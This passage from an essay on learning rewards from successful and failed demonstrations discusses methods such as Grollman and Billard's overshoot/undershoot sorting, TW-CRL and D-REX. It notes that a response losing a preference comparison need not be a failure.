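which favors policies whose features are far from those of the failures. The procedure concentrates first on learning from the successes, then on the failures. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a neural-network version that keeps separate reward parameters for the two kinds of demonstration.

The successes give the learner a target to stay close to while it moves away from the failures. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with section counts, DPO had no such target and overshot.

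Failures alone can also indicate a target if someone sorts them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes a method by Grollman and Billard for tasks that a person attempts but can't complete. The method separates attempts that overshoot the goal from those that undershoot it. Suppose someone throwing a ball at a basket overshoots at 2.6 and 2.9 meters and undershoots at 1.8 and 2.1. The basket must be between 2.1 and 2.6 meters away. If all four throws were labeled only as failures, a robot could avoid repeating them by throwing the ball 5 meters.

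A developer could sort rejected responses in a similar way, for example by separating answers that were too cautious from those not cautious enough. Timing is another kind of structure, which *TW-CRL* (2025) uses in both successful and failed demonstrations to learn a reward. A similar method for written solutions would record where the reasoning went wrong, which an ordinary preference pair doesn't do.

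These methods need information that preference data often lack. Shiarlis and colleagues' method requires labeled failures and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and Grollman and Billard's requires someone to sort the attempts by hand. Both the methods and D-REX also assume that the demonstrations treated as failures did fail. That is reasonable when someone misses the basket, or when developers add the noise themselves, as in D-REX. But a response can lose a comparison without failing at anything. In Chua and colleagues' study, the responses in one of the three positions won on only 14 of the 107 prompts but had majority support on 73. So on at least 59 prompts, a learner that treated every losing response as a failed demonstration would have moved away from an answer that most of the judges accepted.
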